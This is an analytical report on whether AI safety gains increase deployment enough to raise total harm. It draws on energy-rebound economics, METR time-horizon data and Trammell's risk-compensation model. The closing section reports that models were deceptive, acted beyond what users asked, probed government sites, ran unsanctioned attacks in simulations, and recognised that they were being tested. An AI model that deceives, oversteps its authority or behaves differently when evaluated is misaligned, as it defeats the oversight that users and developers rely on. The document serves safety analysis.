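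Sorrell's review argues that backfire is most likely when producers adopt general-purpose technologies, such as steam engines and electric motors, at an early stage. These technologies raise productivity throughout an economy and lead to further inventions. Backfire is much less likely with thermal insulation, which does little besides save energy.

AI agents have most of the features on the first list. They work in many industries, businesses use them in production, and they are at an early stage. But these are features of the agents, and safety improvements to agents differ in how much they encourage wider use. A training method that makes an agent more accurate at everything it does resembles a better steam engine, because it gives users many reasons to expand. A filter that blocks instructions for making weapons is closer to insulation. It makes the system safer without making it better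 at anyone's work, so there is less reason to expect a large rise in use.

### Who bears the cost of a failure

A driver pays for every liter of fuel, so better efficiency lowers the cost of driving. The saving depends on fuel's share of the total cost. Doubling the energy efficiency of a service cuts its total cost by 25% if energy accounts for half of that cost, but by only 5% if energy accounts for a tenth.

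The company that deploys an AI system may not bear all the harm it does. Suppose an action costs 9 cents in computing and human review, and its failures cause an average of 1 cent of harm. If the deployer pays for all the harm, its cost per action is 10 cents, and halving the failure rate cuts that cost by 5%. If other people bear nine-tenths of the harm, the deployer's cost is 9.1 cents, and halving the failure rate cuts it by only about 0.5%. Such a small saving gives the deployer little reason to use the system more. This effect alone should make rebound weaker for AI harm than for energy.

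However, a safety gain may increase use even if the system's owner never paid for accidents, because a regulator may permit a safer system or the public may accept it. The owner also has less reason to limit that growth than a driver who has to buy fuel for every extra trip, since the owner may bear almost none of the harm from an extra action.

Carbon emissions are a closer parallel to AI failures than energy use is, because other people bear most of the damage from both. In one model in Brockway and colleagues' review, efficiency gains in the home reduced energy use, with a rebound of about 40%, but increased carbon emissions, with a rebound above 100%. The local electricity was already low in carbon, so saving it prevented few emissions, and other changes in the economy added more than it prevented. Likewise, a shift toward more dangerous jobs, like the office agent's shift toward payments,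 can make rebound modest when measured by failures but large when measured by harm.

### Safety that costs money

Most of the economy-wide models assume that efficiency improvements are free. Real improvements often cost money, and Dimitropoulos and Sorrell show how this reduces rebound. They extend the price-based definition by adding the elasticity of useful work with respect to equipment costs, multiplied by the elasticity of those costs with respect to efficiency. The first elasticity is normally negative, since people buy less equipment when it costs more. If efficient equipment is more expensive, the second is positive, so the product is negative and rebound shrinks.

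The same correction can turn rebound negative for an AI agent. Suppose that a free 1% gain in reliability would raise use by 0.4%, but achieving it through extra checks raises the price of each action by 0.3%. If customers reduce their use by 1.5% for every 1% rise in price, the higher price lowers use by 0.45%. Overall, use falls by 0.05% and harm falls by slightly more than 1%. Rebound can also turn negative when a safety gain makes the agent less useful. Khazzoom gave small cars as an example of efficiency that costs nothing extra, but their buyers give up legroom and luggage space. Similarly, people may use a chatbot less if it becomes safer by refusing many reasonable requests.

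The timing of safety spending also affects how much a model is used. Once someone has bought an efficient boiler, its price no longer affects how long they run it. Similarly, once a developer has paid for expensive safety training, that training adds nothing to the cost of running the model again. A human check on every action adds to the cost each time, so it continues to limit use.

*Costs of energy efficiency mandates can reverse the sign of rebound* (Fullerton and Ta, 2020) extends the point to a whole economy. In its model, households spend their income on energy, on efficiency features for cars and appliances, and on everything else. A free 10% gain in efficiency would cut total energy use by 4.2% if nobody changed their behavior. But households respond to the savings by using more energy services and buying more of other goods, which offsets about 12% of the reduction.

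Fullerton and Ta then model the same 10% gain under a stricter legal standard. Driving and heating again become cheaper, which encourages use, but the cars and appliances cost more than households would have chosen to pay. Households then have less to spend on everything, including goods that take energy to make. Total rebound is slightly negative, so the standard saves a little more energy than engineers would predict. This result depends on each further improvement costing more than the last. If the extra cost stayed constant, rebound would be slightly positive. Fullerton and Ta intend the numbers as illustrations based on rough assumptions, such as that efficiency features account for 20% of spending on cars and appliances.

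Their most surprising case combines a free improvement with a binding standard, one that already forces households to buy more efficiency than they want. The improvement makes the standard cheaper to meet, so households cut their spending on efficiency features until they only just comply. Efficiency therefore stays the same, and the improvement saves no energy directly. Households spend the money they saved on other things, and total energy use rises by about 0.5%.

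Something similar could happen under a rule that allows an AI system one failure in 10,000 actions. A developer that only just meets the limit and then finds a free way to make its model more reliable could cut human review until the failure rate returns to the limit. Each action would be as risky as before but cheaper, so customers would probably buy more of them. Fullerton and Ta note that a government might respond to such an invention by tightening the standard, a response their model leaves out.

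### Rebound from saved time

The time an activity takes limits many kinds of energy rebound. One set of US figures suggests that the time people spend driving is worth more than six times what they spend on fuel, so cheaper fuel does little to make a long drive more attractive. Sorrell's review describes a trial in which Davis found a similar effect with laundry. Ninety-eight households received washing machines that used 48% less energy and 41% less water per wash, but they washed only 5.6% more clothes by weight. Davis estimated that time accounts for 80% to 90% of the cost of washing clothes.

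That limit is weaker when a technology saves time. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell, following the economist Mathias Binswanger, describe a separate rebound in which people use up the time they save, as when faster transport leads them to travel further. They define it like energy rebound, with time in place of energy, and suggest that it may have raised energy use more than energy efficiency has. People often save time by using more energy, as when they fly instead of taking a ship or wash by machine instead of by hand.

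For an AI agent, the scarce time is usually the supervisor's. Requiring someone to approve every step makes the agent safer but takes more of this time, which limits the number of tasks. Better reliability can increase the number of tasks if people check less as a result. Suppose a reviewer checks every task, and the company then decides that a more reliable agent needs a check on only one task in six. The same reviewer can now cover six times as many tasks. If the new agent fails a third as often and the company fills all of the freed time with new work, the number of failures doubles.

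## Why more reliable agents are used more

A company that checks one task in six instead of every task saves time and money, which it can use to give its agent more work. It might also give the agent jobs that nobody would have trusted it with before, or let it attempt longer ones. Each response leads to a different formula for the deployment elasticity, ε. The formulas are original to this report, though the one for longer tasks builds on published measurements.

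### The full price of an action

Suppose a company uses an agent to translate documents. Each page costs c = $1 in computing, and each bad mistake costs the company L = $100 to put right. If 1% of pages contain such a mistake, the full price of a page is

c + pL = $1 + 0.01 × $100 = $2

Expected losses account for half of that price, so a 1% fall in the failure rate makes a page 0.5% cheaper. Suppose also that the company translates 1.1% more pages for every 1% fall in price. The gain in reliability then leads to 0.55% more pages. In general,

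ε = price elasticity of demand × pL / (c + pL)

with the price elasticity written without its minus sign. As the agent improves, failures become a smaller part of the price and the response fades:

| Failure rate (p) | Full price of a page | Share due to failures | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $21.00 | 95% | 1.05 |
| 10% | $11.00 | 91% | 1.00 |
| 1% | $2.00 | 50% | 0.55 |
| 0.1% | $1.10 | 9% | 0.10 |
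| 0.01% | $1.01 | 1% | 0.01 |

In this example, a reliability gain increases total failures only while the agent gets more than one page in ten wrong. The cost of failures cannot exceed the whole price, so ε cannot exceed the price elasticity. If the price elasticity is 1 or less, the savings from fewer failures cannot cause backfire at any failure rate, as long as severity stays fixed. Growth in use is also limited. Cutting the failure rate from 1% to zero halves the price, which multiplies the number of pages by 2^1.1, or about 2.1.

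The table holds the cost of computing at $1 a page. If that cost fell tenfold along with the failure rate, a page would cost 10 cents in computing and 10 cents in expected losses. Failures would still make up half the price, and ε would stay at 0.55. Cheaper computing, itself a source of independent growth, can therefore also keep the response to reliability from fading.

A deployer who bears none of the losses has L = 0, so the full price doesn't depend on the failure rate and ε is zero. Making the deployer pay for those losses raises ε, but it can still reduce harm. At a 1% failure rate, paying for mistakes doubles the full price of a page, and the company translates less than half as many pages. The next improvement in reliability will then increase its volume more, but from a much lower level.

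### When human review stops

Now suppose a proofreader checks each page for 90 cents and catches nine-tenths of the mistakes before they do damage. The full price is $1.90 + 0.1 × pL with the check and $1 + pL without it. At a failure rate of 1%, both come to $2, so the proofreader saves the company money only when the failure rate is above 1%.

A company that minimizes its costs therefore stops proofreading when the failure rate falls just below 1%. The price barely changes, because the added expected losses roughly equal the proofreader's pay, so volume barely changes either. But ten times as many mistakes now do damage, so in H = V × p × s, average severity rises from $10 to $100 per mistake and total harm rises tenfold. The failure rate would have to fall twentyfold, to about 0.05%, before total harm returned to its level just before the proofreader left.

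Companies may keep checking for longer than this, out of caution or because a rule requires it. The price then does drop suddenly when the checks end. If the company keeps its proofreader until the failure rate reaches 0.1%, ending the checks cuts the price from $1.91 to $1.10, raises volume by 83%, and increases total harm about 18-fold. A company that reduced its checks gradually would spread a similar rise over a wider range of failure rates, making it harder to notice.

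### Jobs with a minimum standard

A shop might accept an agent that gets one product description in twenty wrong, but few employers would accept that in payroll. Once an agent's failure rate falls below what a business will accept for a job, the business can hand over the whole job at once, even if the last improvement was tiny.

The reliability required varies enormously. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, gives success rates of 80%, 99% and 99.9999% as examples of what useful work may require. Rabanser and colleagues cite SIL 4, an engineering standard for safety-critical equipment that requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below 0.001%. They also cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

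To see what such a range implies, suppose that an economy has 100,000 tasks a month, each a single action, with tolerances spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10% down to 0.001%. Then 25,000 tasks have tolerances between 10% and 1%, another 25,000 between 1% and 0.1%, and so on. Owners automate a task once p is below its tolerance, so the number of automated tasks is

V = 25,000 × log₁₀(10% / p)

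Multiplying V by p gives the number of failures, and ε works out to 1 / ln(10% / p).

| Failure rate (p) | Tasks automated | Failures | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2,400 | 194 | 4.5 |
| 4% | 9,900 | 398 | 1.1 |
| 3.7% | 10,800 | 399 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 25,000 | 250 | 0.43 |
| 0.1% | 50,000 | 50 | 0.22 |
| 0.01% | 75,000 | 8 | 0.14 |

When the failure rate halves from 8% to 4%, owners automate about four times as many tasks, so total failures double. When it falls from 1% to 0.1%, the number of tasks only doubles, so total failures fall fivefold. Total failures peak at a failure rate of about 3.7%, which is the most lenient tolerance (10%) divided by e (2.718). The peak depends only on that tolerance, so adding even stricter jobs would not move it.

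The response weakens because the same number of new tasks is a smaller proportional increase as the base grows. Failures could keep rising only if each tenfold cut in the failure rate multiplied the number of automated tasks by more than ten. Growth that large is easy when an agent does almost no work, but it becomes hard once the agent does a quarter of all the work.

An exception arises when the highest acceptable failure rate is about the same for many tasks. Suppose that 10,000 tasks are already automated at a failure rate of 1.1%, and that an insurer will cover another 40,000 only at 1% or below. If the rate falls to 1% and all 50,000 tasks are automated, the number of failures rises from 110 to 500, even though the agent was already in wide use.

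Counting failures also overstates the improvement if jobs are strict because mistakes in them are expensive. Suppose that automating any task is worth $1 to its owner, who bears the losses from failures. An owner who tolerates a failure rate of at most 1% would then lose $100 per failure, and one who tolerates at most 0.001% would lose $100,000. As the failure rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, failures still fall fivefold, but the average cost of a failure rises from $39 to $215, so total harm rises from $9,800 to $10,700. Total harm keeps rising slowly toward about $10,900 and falls only after the failure rate drops below 0.001%, when there are no more tasks to add.

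Those owners are still better off, since each new task is worth $1 to them and their expected loss from it is at most $1. But when other people bear the losses, a new task can cost more than it is worth. An owner who would never pay the $100,000 has little reason to wait until failures are that rare, and might automate the task when the failure rate is still 1%.

An agent can sometimes meet a strict standard even when its average failure rate is too high. If its stated confidence reliably separates easy cases from doubtful ones, the owner can let it handle the easy ones and send the rest to a person. Rabanser and colleagues measure this ability, which they call predictability, and say that it and consistency especially need research. They also found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, even as accuracy rose. Agents may therefore qualify for fewer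 jobs with strict standards than we would expect from their gains in accuracy.

### Longer tasks

Halving an agent's failure risk per step doubles the length of task it can do at a given success rate. At a constant risk of 0.1% per step, an agent has a 90% chance of completing 105 steps without a failure. At 0.05%, it has the same chance of completing 211 steps.

Suppose the risk per step halves and a company responds by giving its agent the same number of tasks, each twice as long. The agent takes twice as many steps, so the number of failures stays the same. If each step counts as an action, ε is exactly 1. Harm rises if a failure in a longer task spoils more work, and it would double if severity were proportional to length.

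As agents become more reliable, most companies can give them tasks that used to be too long, but can't double the length of every task, because the work itself determines how long tasks are. The effect on use therefore depends on how many hours of long tasks are waiting. The table below shows a company that requires 90% success and starts with 1,000 hours of work in tasks of up to an hour. It compares three possible workloads, with tasks grouped into ranges that double in length (half an hour to one hour, one to two hours, and so on). From each range to the next, the number of tasks shrinks by a quarter in the first workload, stays the same in the second, and grows by half in the third.

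| Longest task the agent can take on | Risk per hour of work | Failures if long tasks are scarcer | Failures if equally common | Failures if more common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10.5% | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| 2 hours | 5.3% | 79 | 105 | 158 |
| 4 hours | 2.6% | 59 | 105 | 237 |

Each halving of the risk multiplies failures by the factor by which the number of tasks changes from one doubling of task length to the next, here 0.75, 1 or 1.5. This gives an ε of 0.58, 1 or 1.58 respectively. Unlike the response to lower prices, these values don't fade as the agent improves, as long as the company has longer tasks to hand over.

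A long task, in this sense, is one that can't easily be split up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, makes the same distinction in its published measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It treats 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, and gives the repeated debugging of a complex system as a typical long task. An insurer with many short claims would therefore see a smaller response of this kind than a software company with projects that take weeks.

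### Half-lives and time horizons

METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how long the agent runs, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Ord showed that a simple model fitted METR's original results fairly well. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, measured by the time a human would take, its success rate falls exponentially with the length of the task, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which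 must succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

The length of task an AI agent can finish, measured by how long the task takes a person, has grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives estimates of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 12-hour estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's tests contained few tasks that long. In November 2026 METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

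At that pace, horizons grow tenfold in a year. If the risk of failure per minute is constant throughout a task, that risk must fall to a tenth of its level each year.

But few deployers would accept a 50% failure rate. If the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. When horizons were doubling every seven months, Ord calculated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay is about 22 months.

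### Where constant risk fails

*Is there a half-life* presented constant risk as a starting point, and later evidence has gone against it. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while constant risk predicts about three times. The size of that gap depends on how the horizons are estimated. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) quotes METR's March 2026 figures for an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which put its 50% horizon at about 55 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 20, a ratio of less than three.

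In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant-risk hypothesis. A more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, gives the chance of completing a task of length t as

exp(−(t / λ)^k)

The scale λ sets how long the agent typically lasts. The shape k is 1 if the risk is constant, below 1 if it declines during a task and above 1 if it rises. Every AI model had an estimated k below 1, mostly around 0.6, while humans had one of about 0.37. The difference matters most to deployers who need high success rates, as these calculations for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours show:

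| Required success rate | Longest task with constant risk | Longest task with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.9 hours | 6 hours |
| 90% | 6.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |

Even these figures depend on the choice of curve. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and it implies a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the Weibull's. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain. METR doesn't publish them, because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

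Risk can appear to decline over a task even if agents don't become safer as they work, because some tasks are harder than others of the same length. The hard ones lower the success rate even at short lengths, and the easy ones keep it up at long lengths, which flattens the overall curve. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's type of curve cannot rule out a risk that rises within each task, however accurately the curve is measured. METR's data show how much tasks differ. A GPT-5 agent always succeeded at around a third of the tasks close to its horizon of about two hours, never succeeded at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

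If risk is constant throughout a task, the task length at which four attempts at the same task all succeed half the time should be a quarter of the length at which one attempt does. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which it was only about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter, which suggests that risk rises during a task. Zhao's own tests also favored rising risk for five frontier models in METR's older data, but in the newer data the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. Imprecise measurements of task difficulty could produce the same pattern. Zhao argues that settling the question requires experiments that vary the length of the same task.

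*The Ineliminable Anchor* describes tests in which errors early in a run made models more likely to err at later steps when they answered without extended reasoning. With its reasoning mode turned on, Qwen3 was still fairly accurate at the hundredth turn.

The shape of the curve affects how much a safety gain lengthens the tasks an agent can complete at the same success rate. Halving the risk at every stage of a task multiplies that length by 2^(1/k), which is 2 when risk is constant (k = 1), about 3.2 when k is 0.6 and about 1.4 when k is 2. Whether total failures rise or fall still depends on whether long tasks are more or less common than short ones. If long tasks are more common, failures rise whatever the curve's shape, because the company accepts more tasks at the same success rate.

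The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, while longer tasks get steadily harder. A small improvement could therefore make AI able to do a large block of short tasks at once, like the 40,000 tasks waiting for the insurer's approval. Moving from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks takes a much bigger improvement.

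*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the times humans take to complete tasks and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which agents' time horizons are growing is therefore better established than their current length.

Ordinary work may be much harder for agents than the tests are. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares records of AI use inside OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's horizons. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as in Google's. Naam attributes the gap to the tests' reliance on tasks that a computer can score, which leaves out many of the complications of real work. These multiples are rough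 because they compare company records with extrapolated test results. But deployers decide how much work to hand over based on their own experience. If that experience resembles Naam's figures, companies still have most of their long tasks left to automate.

### More computation per task

An agent can also take more steps on the same tasks because its developer has redesigned it. In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, Zhang and Zhang model companies that build agents on other firms' AI models and choose a design after seeing the price of computing. When that price falls, the companies choose designs with longer chains of reasoning, more memory and more tool use. Zhang and Zhang prove that, under general conditions, total use of computing then grows by a larger percentage than its price falls. They call this a "structural Jevons paradox", and a simulation of their model produces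 the same result.

Total computing is the number of tasks multiplied by the computing per task. If the price halves, customers might order 40% more tasks while developers double the computing each one uses. Total computing then rises 2.8-fold, which implies an elasticity of about 1.5, while the elasticity for tasks alone is about 0.5.

In Zhang and Zhang's model, a lower price prompts the redesign, so the growth doesn't depend on reliability. But better reliability can lead to the same redesign. With a 1% risk per step, a ten-step agent succeeds 90% of the time and a 50-step agent only 61% of the time, so the longer design may not be worth building. Once the risk falls to 0.2%, the 50-step agent succeeds 90% of the time. If a developer then switches to it, just as many tasks fail as before, despite the fivefold drop in risk per step.

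Counting the steps that change something outside the agent is a better way to estimate harm than counting tokens, because extra computation does not always create extra opportunities for harm. An agent that uses half of its steps to check its own work may need twice as many tokens and fail less often. If it used those steps to send more emails and change more files instead, it would have more chances to do damage.

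### When ε is high and when it fades

Lower prices and minimum standards partly reflect the same decision, so adding their elasticities would count some of the response twice. The acceptable failure rate for a job is often just the rate at which the full price of automating it falls below what the job is worth. Longer tasks and more elaborate designs add to the response, because ε, measured in steps, is the elasticity of the number of tasks plus the elasticity of steps per task. If a 1% gain in reliability leads to 0.7% more tasks and makes the average task 0.5% longer, ε is 1.2 and failures rise, although neither increase alone would be enough to raise them.

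An elasticity above 1 is therefore most likely for an agent that still fails often, whose deployer pays for the failures, and that has so far taken over only a small part of the work it could do. Software agents that attempt projects lasting several days fit this description better than most. A bookkeeping agent that fails once in 10,000 entries and already handles all of a company's books is at the other extreme. Failures add almost nothing to the cost of using it, and the company has no more entries to give it, so nearly all of the next safety gain will reduce harm.

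The response can strengthen again in a mature system when a company drops human review, a regulator or insurer opens a whole category of work, or a developer adds capabilities that make new tasks possible. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a workplace where several of these responses may be occurring together. Researchers there often run several coding agents at once, and their total use is growing rapidly. The agents are also handling more complex tasks and succeeding at them more often. This pattern is consistent with a high ε, but the agents became more capable over the same months, so the growth in use cannot be credited to reliability alone.

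## When developers spend safety gains on capability or scale

Developers decide how capable to make AI agents and how widely to release them, and a safety gain can affect both decisions. If a new training method makes a model less likely to deceive people, its developer may release a more powerful version than it otherwise would have, or offer the current one to more customers. Taking more risk in response to a safety improvement is called risk compensation. In *Notes on risk compensation*, Philip Trammell suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, may already have had this effect. It makes models more reliable, which may make some developers comfortable releasing more capable ones.

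### A developer that weighs capability against survival

Trammell's model has one developer and one possible disaster, an existential catastrophe. People outside the developer do an amount S of safety work. The developer then chooses C, which represents its AI's capability, how widely the AI is deployed, or both. The probability of survival is exp(−C/S), which falls as C increases and rises as S increases.

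Catastrophe is worth zero to the developer, and survival is worth C + k. Here k is the value of having no AI at all, compared with catastrophe. It is positive if the developer would rather live without AI than die because of it. The developer therefore chooses C to maximize

(C + k) × exp(−C/S)

A small increase in C raises the value of survival by the fraction 1/(C + k) for each unit added, and lowers the probability of survival by the fraction 1/S. The developer stops where the two are equal, which gives

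C = S − k

and a survival probability of exp(−(1 − k/S)). If S is below k, the developer builds nothing and survival is certain. With k = 1, the results are:

| Safety work (S) | Developer's choice (C) | Probability of survival | Developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 4.1 |

In this example, ten times as much safety work cuts the chance of survival from 100% to 41%. The developer is careful and well informed, but accepts the danger because its expected payoff quadruples.

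The exponent C/S has the same form as deployment volume divided by reliability, so the backfire condition applies to it. Each extra unit of S leads to one extra unit of C, so the elasticity of C with respect to S is S/(S − k). With k = 1, the elasticity is 2 at S = 2 and about 1.1 at S = 10, and it exceeds 1 whenever k is positive. If k is zero, the elasticity is exactly 1 and survival stays at 37% regardless of the amount of safety work. Safety work raises survival only if k is negative, meaning that the developer considers life without AI worse than catastrophe.

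This is because the developer's best choice makes C + k equal to S. When S doubles, C + k must double too, and since k is fixed, C must more than double. With k = 1, for example, going from S = 2 to S = 4 takes C from 1 to 3. Trammell compares safety work to a better way of growing carrots. Cheaper carrots may lead a shopper to buy more potatoes, the same number or fewer. Similarly, a developer that can gain capability while giving up less survival may not choose any more survival overall.

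A developer can also overestimate what safety work achieves. If it always believes that the amount of safety work done is twice the actual amount, it chooses C = 2S − k, and survival at S = 10 is 15% instead of 41%. An overestimate that grows with S does more damage. Suppose k is zero and the developer treats each doubling of safety work as a fourfold gain. Doubling S from 1 to 2 then cuts survival from 37% to 14%, whereas a developer with an accurate estimate would have kept it at 37%.

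All these results assume that the developer chooses C after the safety work is done. If it has already committed to a level of C, more safety work raises survival. Real cases fall between these two, because developers take time to respond to new research, and the world is safer until they do.

### Where capability stops being worth more

The model also assumes that C can grow without limit. If capability and deployment instead bring no further benefit beyond C = 9, the developer expands until S reaches 10 and then keeps C at 9. Survival falls to a low of 41%, then recovers to 64% at S = 20 and 91% at S = 100. It doesn't return to 61%, the level that the developer's caution had provided at S = 2, until S reaches 18.

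Trammell illustrates this U-shape with airplanes. If they still crashed as often per flight as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and there would be fewer crashes than there are today. Once they were safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly reduced the chance of a crash on each flight. Airlines had little reason to give up that gain, because even the most reckless flying would save passengers only a few minutes and a little money. But total crashes can rise even as crashes per flight fall, so the example shows a full recovery only if the number of flights grew more slowly than safety per flight.

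The sudden stop at C = 9 is artificial. Trammell expects that making planes 1% safer would still increase flying or reduce care slightly, but by less than 1%. The response should be much stronger where danger keeps use far below what people would otherwise choose. For example, if heroin became as safe as alcohol, Trammell thinks more people would eventually use it than now drink, and it would kill more people than alcohol does.

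How much of the range is dangerous depends on the survival formula. Trammell writes that the results also hold if survival is S/(C + S), but they do not carry over exactly. Under that formula, the developer's payoff keeps rising with C whenever S exceeds k, so the developer raises C to the limit. With k = 1 and a limit of 9, survival drops from 100% to 10% as soon as S passes 1, then climbs with further safety work, reaching 53% at S = 10. Safety work between S = 2 and S = 10 therefore raises survival under this formula but lowers it under the other, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth for AI.

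### Competition between developers

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive model of firms competing to build a risky technology. Each firm can gain performance by accepting more risk. A safety breakthrough makes systems safer at any given level of performance, but it also lets firms build riskier, more capable systems to beat their rivals. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the tool with Trager, explains that competition can completely erode the benefit of the breakthrough.

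Firms can trade safety gains for performance only up to what the group calls the performance boundary, the level at which further performance becomes prohibitively expensive. Firms that care little about safety may already be there. They aren't limiting performance for the sake of safety, so a safety gain reduces risk. More cautious firms stay below the boundary and can use the gain to increase performance. In one example from the tool, lowering the cost of alignment doesn't improve total safety until the cost is low enough for firms to reach the boundary.

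Trammell's model likewise limits C to 9, so we can compare a reckless developer, who always chooses 9, with a cautious one. Safety research that increases S from 2 to 10 raises the chance of survival from 1% to 41% with the reckless developer, but lowers it from 61% to 41% with the cautious one. Even so, the cautious developer is never the more dangerous of the two.

Modeling Cooperation nevertheless considers it "highly unlikely" that a safety improvement would raise total risk in practice. In the competition model, that result requires both an improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular formula for who wins. Trammell's model also assumes that the improvement works at every level, since doubling S allows exactly twice as much capability at the same risk, however large C already is. Many real safety measures are narrower. A monitor that can check an agent's emails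 may be useless for checking its scientific research, so it gives the developer no reason to release a much more capable research agent.

Trammell also expects risk compensation to be only partial in most cases, because safety efforts whose effects have been measured usually seem to achieve some of what was intended. To limit risk compensation, Trammell recommends improving the safety of medium-capability systems that developers will deploy anyway, without making more powerful systems equally attractive to deploy.

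Cheaper computing can affect safety even if nobody makes a safety breakthrough. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that divide their computing between safety and performance. More computing for safety improves the odds of avoiding disaster, but higher performance can make safety harder to achieve. If a developer multiplies both kinds of computing by c, those odds change by the factor

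c^(α − θβ)

where α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to computing, and θ measures how much performance gets in the way of safety. With α and β both at 0.5, doubling all computing raises the odds by 19% if θ is 0.5 but lowers them by 16% if θ is 1.5. Lower computing prices may therefore change the risk of each system as well as the amount of use.

Competition can also turn a gradual response into an abrupt one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms face no risk of disaster if they stay level with a rising safety threshold. In one case, the threshold rises half as fast as a firm can develop, the hazard is constant above the threshold, and a firm's own progress affects its profit at a rate of 2, while its rival's progress affects it at a rate of 1. Permanent restraint is then an equilibrium only if the hazard is at least 0.5, and permanent racing only if it is at most 1.

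If a safety measure cut the hazard above the threshold from 1.2 to 0.4, firms that had stayed at the threshold, at no risk, would start racing and face a hazard of 0.4. But if safety research also made the threshold rise 90% as fast as firms can develop, restraint would be an equilibrium at any hazard of at least 0.1, and racing would be one only up to 0.2. The firms would then have reason to hold back again at 0.4.

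### Whether developers are holding back

Risk compensation can happen only if safety concerns are holding developers back. A commenter on Trammell's post doubts that they are, at least by much. If developers are already going almost as fast as they would with no safety concerns, and continue until AI brings either catastrophe or great benefits, safety work lowers risk without speeding them up much.

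Trammell agreed that there was little restraint at the time, but replied that this could well change. Safety concerns would restrain developers much more if they could build systems that would bring enormous benefits if they worked but might cause a catastrophe. More safety work would then have a much larger effect on what developers released.

OpenAI has since shown some restraint of this kind. On September 28, 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was highly deceptive and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed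 apps*, people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help.

The decision had a commercial cost. It came just before OpenAI's developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

Days earlier, OpenAI had also paused training of its latest models, after disclosing that its agents had acted unexpectedly while searching US government websites. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that it was the company's second pause in three months. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". In Trammell's model, this was a promise to raise C once S had risen.

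These decisions show that developers exercise some restraint, but not how much. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, which carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A company that sells one risky model and withholds a riskier successor may be taking only slightly less risk than it would if it ignored safety.

They also don't show that fixing GPT-6.1 Astra's failings would have raised total harm. Jackson reports that OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while working on those failings. If a repaired version did the same work as GPT-6 Astra with fewer failures, harm would fall. If it met the release standard and customers then gave it far more work with less supervision, harm could rise, as when an agent qualifies for a whole category of jobs at once. Determining which outcome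 would occur would require usage and incident records for both models.

The company may have been responding to outside pressure as well as to the risk itself, since lawmakers and technical experts were urging AI developers to slow down at the time. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that a developer under outside pressure will choose measures that satisfy its critics, which may not be the ones that reduce risk most efficiently. A visible but weak safeguard could then lead the developer to relax its restraint more than an effective one that few people notice. Better test results could have the same effect. GPT-6 Astra often appeared to recognize that it was in a simulation, so a successor might score well in tests without behaving equally well in real use.

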